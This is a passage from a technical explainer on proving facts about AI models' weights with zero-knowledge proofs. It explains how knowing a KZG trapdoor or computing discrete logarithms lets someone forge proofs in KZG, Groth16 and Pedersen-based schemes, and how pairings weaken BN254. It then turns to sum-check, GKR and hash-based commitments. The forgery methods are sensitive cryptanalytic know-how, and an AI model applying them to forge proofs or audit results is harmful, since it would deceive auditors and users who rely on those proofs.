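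The blockchain Ethereum, for example, uses KZG to let participants check that bulk data is available without downloading all of it. Babbush and colleagues point out that someone with τ could make participants accept data that nobody can reconstruct. The forgeries would work until Ethereum created a new setup, which one more quantum computation would break. The quantum computer would not need to be fast, because the setup's points stay public for years.

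Such an attack might go unnoticed. Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from, also relies on this kind of setup. According to Babbush and colleagues, attackers could withdraw more than they had deposited, and nobody would notice until the pool of deposits was empty. An AI audit has no balance to run out, so forged test results might never be discovered.

**Setup ceremonies.** Even without a quantum computer, someone who runs the setup alone could keep τ. Many projects therefore hold a ceremony in which participants build τ together. The first participant picks a secret τ₁ and publishes the points τ₁G, τ₁²G and so on. The next picks τ₂ and multiplies the i-th point by τ₂ⁱ, which turns τ₁ⁱG into (τ₁τ₂)ⁱG. In the example above, two participants with the secrets 2 and 11 would produce τ = 5, because 2 × 11 = 22, which leaves remainder 5 when divided by 17. Each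 participant also proves that they know their own secret, that it is not zero, and that the points still form a sequence of powers.

Reconstructing τ from the secrets requires all of them, so the ceremony is safe if just one participant deletes theirs. Wang and colleagues count 141,416 contributions to Ethereum's ceremony. Zcash's 2016 ceremony, perhaps the first of its kind, had six participants.

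A ceremony offers no protection against Shor's algorithm, however many people take part. The algorithm needs only G and τG, not the participants' secrets, and the ceremony has to publish both points because provers cannot commit without them. Refreshing the setup doesn't help either. *Kate-Zaverucha-Goldberg (KZG) Constant-Sized Polynomial Commitments* describes how anyone can multiply a new random number into τ, but the new trapdoor is still the discrete logarithm of a public point.

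A ceremony also cannot make up for a faulty protocol. After Zcash's 2016 ceremony, the cryptographer Ariel Gabizon discovered that the underlying protocol published some points that no honest user needed. Anyone with these points and a single valid proof could construct proofs of false statements, and so create coins from nothing. Wang and colleagues stress that the fault lay in the protocol's design, not in how the participants carried out the ceremony.

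Using larger curves, with a group order of 1,024 bits instead of 256, would increase the work for general attacks that run on ordinary computers from about 2^128 steps to about 2^512. Babbush and colleagues estimate that Shor's algorithm would be only about 64 times slower and would need roughly four times as many qubits. They expect the first attacks on 1,024-bit curves to come soon after the first on 256-bit curves, and call the benefit "at best, partial and temporary".

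### What stays secret

An attacker who knows τ can forge proofs but doesn't automatically learn the weights, because a plain KZG commitment encodes only one value of the polynomial, f(τ), whatever its degree. Even someone with an ordinary computer can use the commitment to test guesses about the weights, though. As zkSecurity notes, equal commitments imply equal polynomials, so someone who suspects a company is using a particular public model could commit to that model's weights and compare the two commitments.

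A quantum attacker can also calculate f(τ) by running Shor's algorithm on G and C, with a separate quantum computation for each commitment. In the example, the attacker learns that f(5) = 4, which rules out all but 289 of the 4,913 polynomials of degree at most 2. For a polynomial that holds a million 8-bit weights, f(τ) reveals at most about 255 of the 8 million bits. Short secrets are less safe. Twenty 8-bit weights have only 2^160 possible combinations, so almost certainly only one of them matches f(τ), and standard lattice methods could find it.

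Blinding the commitment removes even this leak. Kate and colleagues described a second version of their scheme that adds a commitment to a random polynomial. zkSecurity presents a more efficient variant, in which the prover picks a random number s and publishes C = f(τ)G + sB, where B is another point from the setup. As in Pedersen's commitment, s hides f even from an attacker who can compute discrete logarithms. An opening proof in this variant has two points instead of one.

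PLONK instead blinds the polynomials by adding random terms before committing to them, and Sefranek's proof that PLONK is zero-knowledge depends on these terms. The protection exists only if the software adds them. Many blockchain systems use short proofs to save computation rather than to keep secrets, and their software can leave out the blinding.

### Groth16 and schemes without a trapdoor

Groth16, a system from 2016 with even shorter proofs than PLONK, doesn't use a polynomial commitment. A proof consists of three points, which hide the numbers a, b and k, and the verifier uses pairings to check that

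ab = αβ + γℓ + δk.

Here α, β, γ and δ are secrets from the setup, and ℓ depends on the statement. The points αG, βH, γH and δH are public, and anyone can compute ℓG.

A forger can copy αG and βH as the first two points of the proof. Then ab equals αβ, and the equation reduces to γℓ + δk = 0, so the third point must be kG, where k = −(γ/δ)ℓ. The ratio γ/δ is the discrete logarithm of γH with respect to δH, and one run of Shor's algorithm finds it. The forger then multiplies ℓG by −γ/δ to get the third point. The forger can reuse the same ratio to forge proofs of every other statement under that setup.

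Groth16 needs a new setup for each circuit (the list of equations that describes a computation), while one KZG setup for PLONK serves all circuits up to a certain size. An attacker targeting Groth16 would therefore have to run the quantum computer again for every model architecture. Babbush and colleagues warn that someone with the trapdoor for Sapling, an older Zcash payment system that uses Groth16, could create coins unnoticed.

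Other elliptic-curve schemes have a "transparent" setup, which involves no secrets. Pedersen's commitment, for instance, extends to polynomials as C = f₀G₀ + f₁G₁ + … + f_dG_d, usually with a random blinding term. The designers derive the points G₀, …, G_d by hashing a public phrase, so nobody knows how they are related. This removes the risk of a leaked trapdoor, but a quantum computer can still find the relations, such as the number t for which G₁ = tG₀.

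A forger who knows t can add any s to f₁ and subtract st from f₀. The commitment stays the same because sG₁ − stG₀ = 0, but the polynomial's value at z changes by s(z − t). If z ≠ t, the forger can choose s to get any value they need. For example, suppose t = 5 modulo 17 and the polynomial is 3 + 2X. Its commitment is 13G₀ and its value at 2 is 7. With s = 10, the polynomial becomes 4 + 12X. The commitment is still 13G₀, since 4 + 12·5 = 64 leaves remainder 13, but the value at 2 is now 11. The forger has to compute only one discrete logarithm to find t, however many points the setup contains.

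The forger in this case must already know one polynomial that matches C, as a company cheating with its own commitment would. An outsider would need a second quantum computation to find the number m with C = mG₀, and could then open C as the constant polynomial m and alter that polynomial. With KZG, τ alone is enough to forge openings of a stranger's commitment. KZG's trapdoor can also leak today if every participant in a ceremony is dishonest or careless, whereas nobody can find t until someone can compute discrete logarithms.

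Inner-product arguments, Hyrax and Dory build on Pedersen-type commitments and differ in how they shorten the opening. In an inner-product argument, such as the one in the proof system Bulletproofs, the prover repeatedly folds the list of coefficients in half and sends two points per round. Hyrax arranges the coefficients in a square and commits to each row. Dory does the same, then combines the row commitments into one by pairing each with a point from a second group. In all three, a forger can change two coefficients as above without changing any commitment, then follow the rest of the protocol honestly. The table compares their costs with KZG's. The entries for KZG, inner-product arguments and Dory follow Wang and colleagues.

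| Scheme | Secret created in the setup | Opening proof for 2^20 coefficients | Verifier's work for n coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| KZG | τ | 1 point | constant |
| Inner-product argument | none | about 40 points | proportional to n |
| Hyrax | none | about 1,000 field elements | proportional to √n |
| Dory | none | about 120 group elements | proportional to log n |

Babbush and colleagues are inconsistent about whether one quantum computation can permanently break the transparent schemes. They list Bulletproofs among the protocols open to on-setup attacks, but say Zcash's newer payment system, Orchard, eliminated such attacks because its proof system, Halo 2, has no trusted setup. Like Bulletproofs, Halo 2 relies on an inner-product argument over points fixed in advance. Knowing the discrete logarithm between two of those points would let a forger reopen commitments to different values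 in every later proof, so Halo 2 is open to a reusable break even though it has no trapdoor.

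## How close is the danger, and is KZG safe against today's computers?

No quantum computer known in 2026 is close to large enough to attack KZG. Ordinary computers may be the more immediate danger. Most KZG systems use the elliptic curve BN254 or BLS12-381. On 6 December 2026, the Ethereum Foundation warned that today's computers can attack BN254. BLS12-381 has a larger safety margin.

### What a quantum attack would take

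A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Even on good hardware, about one in a thousand operations on physical qubits has an error, so a long calculation would fail without error correction. Error correction spreads each qubit of the algorithm, called a logical qubit, over hundreds of physical qubits and repairs errors as they occur. The running time depends mostly on the number of Toffoli gates, which are operations that flip one qubit if two others are both 1.

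In 2026, Babbush and colleagues, most of them at Google Quantum AI, estimated the resources Shor's algorithm would need to compute a discrete logarithm on secp256k1, the 256-bit curve used for Bitcoin's signatures. They described two versions of the attack.

| Version | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer qubits | 1,200 | 90 million | 23 minutes |
| Fewer gates | 1,450 | 70 million | 18 minutes |

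Either version would fit on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, given an error rate of one in a thousand and a flat chip on which each qubit connects to four neighbours. The running times are based on control electronics that take 10 microseconds to react to a measurement, plus 50% for overhead, so each gate takes 15 microseconds and 70 million gates take 1,050 seconds.

Earlier designs were either larger or much slower. One by Daniel Litinski needed about 9 million physical qubits. Another, by Clémence Chevignard and colleagues, needed only 1,100 logical qubits but more than 100 billion Toffoli gates, which would take over 17 days at the same speed. Someone attacking a KZG setup could wait that long, but logical qubits must be more reliable for a longer calculation, so each one requires more physical qubits.

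Google's team withheld the circuits to avoid helping attackers. Instead, it published a zero-knowledge proof that it has a circuit of the stated size that correctly adds points on secp256k1 for nine thousand random inputs. The proof was meant to support the gate and logical-qubit counts, because point addition accounts for most of the computation in Shor's algorithm, but the proof's software turned out to have a flaw. The figure of 500,000 physical qubits also depends on the hardware assumptions, which no such proof can confirm.

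### How far away the hardware is

Google's most advanced chip has roughly 105 qubits, according to *What Google's Quantum Paper Means for Crypto*, a post by Succinct, whose software Google used for its proof. The attack would need almost 5,000 times as many. Google's existing processors already achieve the error rate the attack assumes, so the challenge is to keep errors that low on a far larger machine.

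Estimates of how many physical qubits an attack would need are also falling. Google's is about a twentieth of Litinski's. Babbush and colleagues think that more efficient error-correcting codes could reduce the number to around 100,000, but these codes require each qubit to connect to seven others, some far away on the chip. Nobody has demonstrated that on superconducting hardware.

Machines that use trapped ions or neutral atoms as qubits run about 100 to 1,000 times slower than superconducting ones, so an attack that takes a superconducting machine 18 minutes would take them between 30 hours and 13 days. That is too slow to intercept a Bitcoin payment, which normally settles within minutes, but fast enough to find τ.

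Babbush and colleagues doubt that successful attacks on smaller curves will provide a warning. They expect progress to come in jumps, as engineers overcome obstacles to building larger machines. If a design overcomes all of these obstacles before anyone uses it to break a 32-bit curve, a 256-bit curve could be broken soon afterwards. The builders may also keep their progress secret.

Forecasts are therefore uncertain. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, a co-author of the Google paper, sees "at least a 10% chance" that a quantum computer will recover a secp256k1 key by 2032. According to Succinct, most people previously expected such attacks in the late 2030s or the 2040s. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that a presidential order of June 2026 requires the most important federal systems to adopt post-quantum methods for keys by 2030 and for signatures by 2031, and all other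 systems to do so by 2035. If an AI company publishes a commitment to a model's weights in 2026 and must honour it for ten years, the commitment would have to stay binding until 2036, after the last of these deadlines.

### From Bitcoin's curve to KZG's

Google's estimate applies directly only to secp256k1. For a curve whose field and group both have n-bit sizes, the circuits need about 4.5n logical qubits. BN254 has 254-bit sizes, so attacking it would take almost the same number of qubits as attacking secp256k1. It may take somewhat more gates, because secp256k1's prime is very close to a power of two, which makes remainders easier to compute, and BN254's prime is not close to one.

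BLS12-381 has a group order of 255 bits, but the coordinates of its points have 381. Scaling the secp256k1 estimate by coordinate size gives about 1,700 logical qubits. The number of point additions would stay about the same, but each would need around (381/256)² ≈ 2.2 times as many gates. This suggests 155 to 200 million Toffoli gates and a running time of 40 to 50 minutes. These rough extrapolations indicate that a machine able to break BLS12-381 would need to be only modestly larger than one able to break secp256k1.

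### How the pairing helps an attacker

The best known direct attack on BN254 takes an ordinary computer roughly 2^127 steps. The pairing allows an indirect attack, which Alfred Menezes, Tatsuaki Okamoto and Scott Vanstone described in 1991. From the public setup points G, τG and H, the attacker computes

g = e(G, H) and h = e(τG, H) = g^τ.

Both g and h belong to a finite field, so finding τ is now a discrete logarithm problem in that field. If the curve's coordinates are numbers modulo p, the field has p^k elements, where k is the curve's embedding degree. *Why BN254, and when to switch off it* (2026) notes that BN254 has a 254-bit prime and embedding degree 12. An element of its field therefore takes about 3,048 bits to write down.

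Despite the field's size, τ is easier to recover there, because an attacker can factor numbers into small primes. Suppose an attacker wants the exponent x for which 2^x = 61 modulo 101. Since 2^100 = 1 modulo 101, the attacker can reduce exponents modulo 100.

1. The attacker looks for powers of 2 that have only small prime factors. For example, 2^7 = 128 leaves remainder 27 = 3³, and 2^9 = 512 leaves remainder 7.
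2. These results give the exponents of the small primes. If 3 = 2^a, then 3a = 7 modulo 100, so a = 69. The exponent of 7 is 9.
3. The attacker multiplies the target by powers of 2 until the result also splits into small primes. Doubling 61 gives 122, which leaves remainder 21 = 3·7. Therefore x + 1 = 69 + 9 = 78, and x = 77.

No one knows a comparable way to split points on the elliptic curves used in KZG, so direct attacks on those curves are very slow.

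The number field sieve is a much more powerful version of this method. It represents field elements so that the numbers to be factored stay small, since small numbers are more likely to have only small prime factors. The attacker first collects a vast number of relations between the primes, then solves them as a system of linear equations, and finally turns to the target. Most of the work is in the first two stages, which depend only on the field. Once an attacker has completed them for BN254, finding τ for another BN254 setup takes comparatively little work, so a new setup ceremony would give little protection.

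### From 128 bits to about 78

A scheme has b bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^b steps. The designers of BN254 aimed for 128 bits. For a field with Q elements, the number field sieve takes roughly

exp(c · (ln Q)^(1/3) · (ln ln Q)^(2/3))

steps, where c depends on the variant. Until 2016, the best value of c for fields like BN254's was about 1.92, which gives roughly 2^138 steps. The direct attack on the curve was faster, so the pairing did not seem to weaken BN254.

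In 2016, Taechan Kim and Razvan Barbulescu reduced c to about 1.53, which lowers the estimate to about 2^110. Their method, the special tower number field sieve, uses two features of BN254. Its embedding degree, 12, can be factored, for instance as 3·4, so the attacker can build the field in stages. Its prime comes from a short formula, p = 36u⁴ + 36u³ + 24u² + 6u + 1 for a particular number u, whose small coefficients help keep the numbers in the calculation small. The same features make BN254 efficient for honest users.

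The formula ignores lower-order factors, and more detailed estimates are lower. Zellic's *BN254 security level*, part of a security firm's audit, estimates the curve's security at around 102 bits, which means an attack takes about 67 million (2^26) times less computation than the designers intended. Zcash moved to BLS12-381 for this reason. Many other projects kept BN254, partly because for years it was the only pairing curve with built-in operations on Ethereum.

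The 2016 method also applies to BLS12-381, which has embedding degree 12 and a prime of special form. But its field elements have about 4,572 bits, and the formula gives roughly 2^130 steps. Detailed estimates of its security have ranged from about 117 to 126 bits.

By early December 2026, people were citing a figure of roughly 78 bits for BN254, another reduction by a factor of about 17 million. For scale, a Bitcoin mining machine that Babbush and colleagues use as a benchmark computes about 110 trillion hashes per second. It would take about 1.5 billion years to compute 2^102 hashes but only 87 years to compute 2^78, and a thousand such machines would compute 2^78 in about a month. These machines can only compute hashes, so they could not run the sieve, and a step of the sieve may take far more computation than a hash.

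### The BN254 warning and the objections to it

Drake and his colleague Antonio Sanso warned on 6 December that people should treat BN254 as insecure even against conventional computers. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the Foundation urged users of the payment-mixing service Tornado Cash to withdraw their funds, but considered ordinary wallets and the Ethereum blockchain safe. Tornado Cash checks withdrawals with Groth16 proofs on BN254. Ethereum's own KZG setup uses BLS12-381, and ordinary wallets use secp256k1, which has no efficiently computable pairing to exploit.

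Charles Guillemet of Ledger, which makes hardware wallets, objected that an attack would need a lot of memory and that the research behind the warning had not been reviewed. A figure such as 78 bits normally counts only the steps in an attack, not the memory it needs. The sieve's linear equations can involve billions of unknowns, and the machines solving them have to exchange data constantly, so an attacker can't simply divide this stage among unconnected computers, as they could with a search through hashes.

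The cryptographer Ariel Gabizon questioned whether BN254's weaknesses compound. Two improvements that each make an attack 4,000 times faster will together make it 16 million times faster only if each keeps its full effect when combined with the other. If one speeds up only the collection of relations, solving the linear equations soon becomes the bottleneck.

Both objections concern how far below 102 bits BN254's security has fallen. Even if they are correct, the curve is still well short of the 128 bits its designers promised, so there is little reason to choose it for a new audit system. It is harder to say whether anyone can forge proofs on BN254 today, because that depends on the cost of memory and on research that outsiders have not yet checked.

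AI auditors have particular reason to be cautious, because the company that makes the proofs has a motive to cheat. Large AI companies are also among the few organisations with computing clusters large enough for such an attack.

The warning also applies to old proofs. If ordinary computers could already find τ for BN254 in 2026, a timestamp from that year would not rule out forgery. Statistical zero knowledge would still hide the weights.

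### What the agencies and AI companies disclosed

On 2 December, four days before the BN254 warning, the US government's National Security Agency (NSA), civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) and Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement. According to Matishak and Martin, it said that AI companies had recently reported discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". It added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography".

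On the same day, the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the agency did not specify what the discoveries were or which systems they affected. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to find and remove several widely used methods, but it doesn't say that anyone has broken or weakened them. Matishak and Martin point out that none of those methods had been approved for national security systems in the first place, so their inclusion in the guidance reveals little about the discoveries.

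Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had separately found "weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, "aren't an immediate threat to the public", do not affect the US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's November papers on lattice cryptography.

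Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, gave a similar account. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but not an immediate threat, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

None of these statements names an algorithm or mentions pairings, so they do not establish a break of BN254 or BLS12-381. Outsiders have tried to infer more. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, who concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves such as P-256 and Curve25519 are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. Valsorda also thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would also need major progress in quantum hardware to be a significant threat, and the NSA did not mention any. Matthew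 Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had received a briefing and advised people to assume the problem affects anything using elliptic curves or RSA, an older system based on factoring.

If Valsorda is right, the effect on KZG would depend on how the attack works. A method that exploits special features of P-256 or Curve25519 might not carry over to pairing curves. A faster general method for computing discrete logarithms on 256-bit curves would probably work on BN254. BLS12-381 has 381-bit coordinates but a 255-bit group order, so its safety would depend on which size determines how much computation the attack needs.

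## Which part of a proof already withstands a quantum computer?

An attack on BN254 or BLS12-381, by a quantum computer or an ordinary one, breaks the polynomial commitment but doesn't affect the interactive protocol, in which the prover answers random questions about polynomials. That protocol is a proof in the strict sense. *Post-Quantum Zero-Knowledge with Space-Bounded Simulation* (2022) requires such a proof to be sound against every prover, whatever quantum state it holds. Anyone securing a KZG-based system can therefore concentrate on the commitment and the hashing.

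ZKProof (2020) credits the sum-check protocol to Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. In *Sum-check Is All You Need*, Thaler (2025) argues that the fastest proof systems depend on this protocol.

### Sum-check on one neuron

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose the weights are 3 and 5, the inputs are 2 and 4, and all arithmetic is modulo 17. The sum is 3·2 + 5·4 = 26, which is 9 modulo 17. The company claims the result is 9. For now, the auditor knows the weights.

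Number the two positions k = 0 and k = 1. The line 3 + 2k passes through the weights at these positions, and the line 2 + 2k passes through the inputs. Their product is

g(k) = (3 + 2k)(2 + 2k) = 6 + 10k + 4k²,

so the company's claim is that g(0) + g(1) = 9.

1. The company sends the coefficients of g.
2. The auditor checks the sum: g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 20 = 26, which is 9.
3. The auditor draws a random k between 0 and 16, say 4. The company's polynomial gives 6 + 40 + 64 = 110, which is 8. The auditor's own two lines give 11 and 10, and 11·10 is also 8, so the auditor accepts.

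Now suppose the company claims that the result is 10. It cannot send g, because it needs a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 10. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, and the company can reach that limit. For example, 11 + 3k + 2k² passes the first check because 11 + 16 = 27, which is 10 modulo 17. It agrees with g at k = 2 and k = 3, so the lie succeeds for 2 of the 17 possible draws. At k = 4 it gives 4 instead of 8, and the auditor rejects.

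A quantum computer cannot improve these odds, because the company must send its polynomial before the auditor draws k, and no false polynomial agrees with g at more than two points. In the attack by Ambainis and colleagues, the prover holds a superposition of answers until the question arrives. That doesn't help here, because the auditor already has one definite polynomial, whose coefficients fix the answer for every k. These odds follow from counting points, without rewinding the prover, so the rewinding technique of Chiesa and colleagues isn't needed.

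With a 254-bit prime instead of 17, the chance that a false claim passes falls from 2/17 to below 2^−252. This chance rises slightly for neurons with more inputs. Numbering the inputs of a neuron with 4,096 of them takes 12 bits, so the weights and inputs become polynomials in 12 variables, one per bit, with degree at most 1 in each. In the first round, the company adds up the products of weights and inputs over all settings of the last 11 bits and sends the result as a polynomial in the first variable. The auditor checks that this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total, then replaces the first variable with a random field element. This leaves a claim about a sum with half as many terms.

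After 12 rounds, all that remains is the product of one value of the weight polynomial and one value of the input polynomial. The company has sent only 36 field elements. A false claim goes undetected with probability at most 12·2/p, which is below 2^−248.

### From one neuron to a whole network

A layer of neurons processing a batch of inputs computes a matrix product, A·B = C. *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013) showed how to check the whole product with one sum-check. If A, B and C are extended to polynomials in the same way as the weights above, the formula C(i,j) = Σ A(i,k)·B(k,j) still holds when any field elements replace the bits of i and j. The verifier picks random field elements for i and j, which leaves a sum over k, the same problem as for the neuron.

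In Thaler's test on matrices with 2,048 rows and columns, multiplying them took 18.23 seconds with ordinary integers and 73.65 seconds in a finite field. Computing the prover's messages took another 0.13 seconds, far less than the field arithmetic. The verifier took 2.89 seconds.

Freivalds' test requires even less work from the prover, who only has to send C. But in a network, C is the input to the next layer, so the company would have to send every layer's intermediate results. Thaler's protocol avoids this because it ends with a claim about one value of each matrix, and another sum-check can check that claim. For a calculation that uses repeated matrix products on a graph with a million nodes, Thaler estimates that this reduces the communication from terabytes to kilobytes.

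Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum had already published a more general protocol, now known as GKR, in 2008. It handles any calculation arranged in layers of additions and multiplications. The company announces the output, and a sum-check turns the claim about that output into a claim about the layer before it. Repeating this layer by layer leaves the auditor with a claim about the input, which is easy to check. A multiplication has two inputs, so each sum-check leaves two values to verify. A random step merges them into one, which keeps the number of claims from doubling at every layer.

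GKR works best when the connections between layers follow a regular pattern. Otherwise, the verifier must first do a lot of computation to process them. Neural networks suit it well, since the neurons in a layer all do the same calculation with different numbers. Peng and colleagues say that many proof systems for neural networks build on sum-check or GKR because of the networks' layered structure.

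### SafetyNets, a proof without cryptography

In *SafetyNets*, Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017) applied these protocols to neural networks and believed they were the first to do so. In their setting, a client pays a cloud server to run a model whose weights both sides know, and worries that the server will save money by running a simpler one.

The network can use only additions and multiplications, so its neurons square their values instead of applying ReLU. Its pooling layers, which shrink an image, add neighbouring values instead of picking the largest. The client itself computes the last step, which turns scores into probabilities. The protocol checks the remaining layers from last to first, alternating between a sum-check for a matrix product and one for the squares. The squares need their own sum-check because the polynomial through the squared values is not the square of the polynomial through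 the values.

The networks recognised 99.4% of handwritten digits and about 75% of speech sounds, which was competitive with versions that used ReLU. The speech network had three hidden layers of 2,000 neurons and about 12 million weights. Checking a batch of results was 8 to 82 times faster than running the network, with the largest speedups on large batches. Proving added about 5% to the server's running time for the same network in field arithmetic, and the two sides exchanged less than 8 kilobytes. The 5% leaves out the extra time needed to use field arithmetic instead of ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

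Ghodsi and colleagues put the chance of missing a wrong result below 2^−30, without relying on any cryptographic assumption. An auditor who has the weights, for instance because the company has published them, could use such a protocol without worrying about quantum computers.

This holds only while the auditor draws the challenges live. With the Fiat–Shamir transform, an error bound of 2^−30 is far too weak, because an ordinary computer can quickly make a billion private attempts. A larger field solves this problem. a16z crypto's *17 misconceptions about SNARKs (and why they hold us back)* (SNARKs are short non-interactive proofs) adds that sum-check has round-by-round soundness, so Fiat–Shamir does not weaken it in the random oracle model. That guarantee does not automatically extend to real hash functions, and GKR combined with Fiat–Shamir has known weaknesses.

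### When the weights are secret

In the neuron example, the auditor calculated the value 11 from the weights. If the weights are secret, the company has to supply that value and can choose one that makes a false claim pass. Suppose it claims that the sum is 10 and sends 11 + 3k + 2k². At k = 4, this gives 4. The auditor knows the input line gives 10, so the company needs a weight value w with 10w = 4. It reports w = 14, since 140 leaves remainder 4, and the auditor accepts. The same trick works for any false sum and almost any k.

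A polynomial commitment prevents this. The company commits to 3 + 2k before the protocol starts, and at the end it must prove that the committed polynomial takes the reported value at k = 4. With KZG, the company can prove 11 but not 14, unless it knows τ. A quantum attacker can therefore lie about the one value that the auditor cannot calculate, without having to break the sum-check.

Thaler points out that a GKR verifier needs no information about the secret data until the very end, when it needs a single value. He credits a 2017 paper by Zhang and colleagues with the idea of supplying that value through a polynomial commitment. The company could avoid cryptography by sending all the weights, but this would reveal them and make the proof long. There is strong evidence that a proof about a large body of secret data cannot be both very short and sound against a prover with unlimited computing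 power.

Sum-check also leaks secrets, even with a perfect commitment. The polynomial 6 + 10k + 4k² has the values 6 and 3 at the two positions. An auditor who knows the inputs, 2 and 4, can divide by them to get the exact weights, 3 and 5. Making sum-check zero-knowledge therefore takes extra work, and Thaler's textbook covers two methods for doing so.

In one method, the company commits to a random polynomial, then adds it to hide g. In the other, it sends commitments to its sum-check messages rather than the messages themselves, and proves that the committed values would pass the auditor's checks. If these are Pedersen commitments, a quantum attacker can open them to other values. The sum-check then loses its unconditional soundness, and replacing only the commitment to the weights will not restore it.

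### What else changes with the commitment

Thaler's textbook describes quantum security as "determined entirely by the polynomial commitment scheme". LayerZero's *Introducing Akita* presents Akita, a lattice-based commitment scheme, as a component "that any proof system can use". These statements suggest that a developer can replace KZG with another commitment scheme without changing the rest of the proof system.

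In September 2026, a16z crypto, part of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, released a new version of Jolt, its system for proving that a computer program ran correctly. The new version uses Akita instead of Dory, an elliptic-curve commitment. The Quantum Insider's *a16z Crypto Rebuilds Jolt Proof System With Post-Quantum Security And Faster Performance* reports that proving became two to three times faster. a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs* reports a tenfold speedup on a laptop, but the old version ran only on the main processor, while the new one also used the graphics chip. Proofs take up less than 100 kilobytes.

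The sum-check core stayed the same, but according to a16z crypto's documentation, *Jolt Alpha*, the two versions "use different fields, commitment layouts, and opening protocols". Zero-knowledge support also depends on the current state of each version, which matters when an audit must keep the model's weights secret.

KZG systems need a large prime field because an elliptic-curve commitment forces the whole proof system to calculate modulo the order of the curve's group. Hash-based commitments allow much smaller fields, which make arithmetic faster but leave less room for large numbers. a16z crypto's *FAQ on Jolt's initial implementation* notes that a 256-bit field can hold the product of two 64-bit numbers without overflow.

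A neuron with 4,096 inputs can produce a sum of around 2^42 if its weights and inputs are 16 bits each. This sum would wrap around in a 31-bit field, and the company could give a valid proof of a wrong result. Developers have to split the numbers into pieces, round more often or use a larger field.

Small fields also make lucky challenges more likely. For the same neuron, the error bound 24/p would be about one in 90 million. Systems with small fields therefore draw their challenges from an extension field, whose elements each consist of several small-field numbers.

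Some commitments require a different kind of arithmetic. *Jolt*, from a16z crypto, describes an earlier plan to adopt a commitment called Binius and switch to binary fields, where addition works like the logical operation XOR. Thaler notes that binary fields, unlike prime fields, cannot imitate ordinary integer arithmetic efficiently. Neural networks with rounded weights consist mostly of integer arithmetic, so binary fields would be a poor choice for many of them.

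A commitment scheme that replaces KZG must support the kind of polynomial the proof system uses. Sum-check ends with a polynomial in many variables, while PLONK uses polynomials in one variable. a16z crypto calls this difference the main complication in combining proof systems with commitments. The replacement must also be extractable, which means that an efficient procedure can recover the committed polynomial from any prover who opens it successfully. Binding does not guarantee extractability, and without extractability the complete proof lacks knowledge soundness.

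KZG commitments can be added together, a shortcut that depends on elliptic curves. Merkle roots cannot, so a hash-based system needs another way to merge claims. This affects systems like PLONK, which according to Thaler often commit to ten or more polynomials, more than those built on GKR, which can commit to just one. Groth16 has no polynomial commitment to replace, so its users would have to move to a different proof system.

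Many systems use recursion to shorten a long proof, which means making a second, shorter proof that the first one is valid. Some recursion methods rely on adding elliptic-curve commitments together, and developers would have to redesign them. Others work with any proof system, but the outer proof can be vulnerable to a quantum computer even if the inner one is not. Thaler gives the example of Polygon Hermez, a blockchain project that wrapped a hash-based proof in a Groth16 proof to make it cheaper to check. The verifier sees only the Groth16 proof, which anyone who can compute discrete logarithms can forge without producing a valid inner proof.

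## How do hash-based proofs do without elliptic curves?

A quantum-safe replacement for KZG has to prove a committed polynomial's value at a chosen point without relying on discrete logarithms. In a hash-based commitment, the prover writes out many more values than it takes to determine the polynomial, commits to the whole list, and lets the verifier inspect a few entries at random. Because of the redundancy, a false claim conflicts with a large share of the list. *Sable* (2026), a system for proving language models' answers, uses this kind of commitment.

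### Committing to a codeword

Take the polynomial f = 1 + 2X + 3X² + 4X³, with all arithmetic modulo 17. Four values would determine it, but the prover computes eight:

| x | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 4 | −4 | 8 | −8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 10 | 15 | 15 | 11 | 7 | 6 | 13 | 16 |

This way of encoding four numbers as eight is a Reed–Solomon code, an error-correcting code from 1960. The list of eight values is a codeword, and the ratio 4/8 = 1/2 is the code's rate. Two different polynomials of degree at most 3 agree at no more than three points, so any two different codewords differ in at least five of the eight positions. A prover who changes a single coefficient therefore has to change most of the list.

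The prover hashes the eight entries into a Merkle tree and publishes the root as the commitment. The setup is a field, a list of points and a hash function, all public. Nobody picks a secret number such as KZG's τ, so there is no trapdoor for a participant to leak or for Shor's algorithm to compute.

The verifier still has to check that the list is a codeword and not eight arbitrary numbers. Reading the whole list would reveal the weights and, for a large model, would take too long.

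### FRI on a small example

FRI is a test that needs only a few entries. Ben-Sasson, Bentov and colleagues (2017), in *Fast Reed-Solomon Interactive Oracle Proofs of Proximity*, based it on the same idea as the fast Fourier transform, which is to separate a polynomial's even powers from its odd ones:

f(X) = (1 + 3X²) + X·(2 + 4X²).

The polynomial 1 + 2X + 3X² + 4X³ splits into an even half, 1 + 3Y, and an odd half, 2 + 4Y, where Y stands for X². The verifier sends a random challenge. The prover multiplies the odd half by the challenge and adds the even half, which gives a polynomial with half as many coefficients as the original.

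1. The prover commits to the eight values of f.
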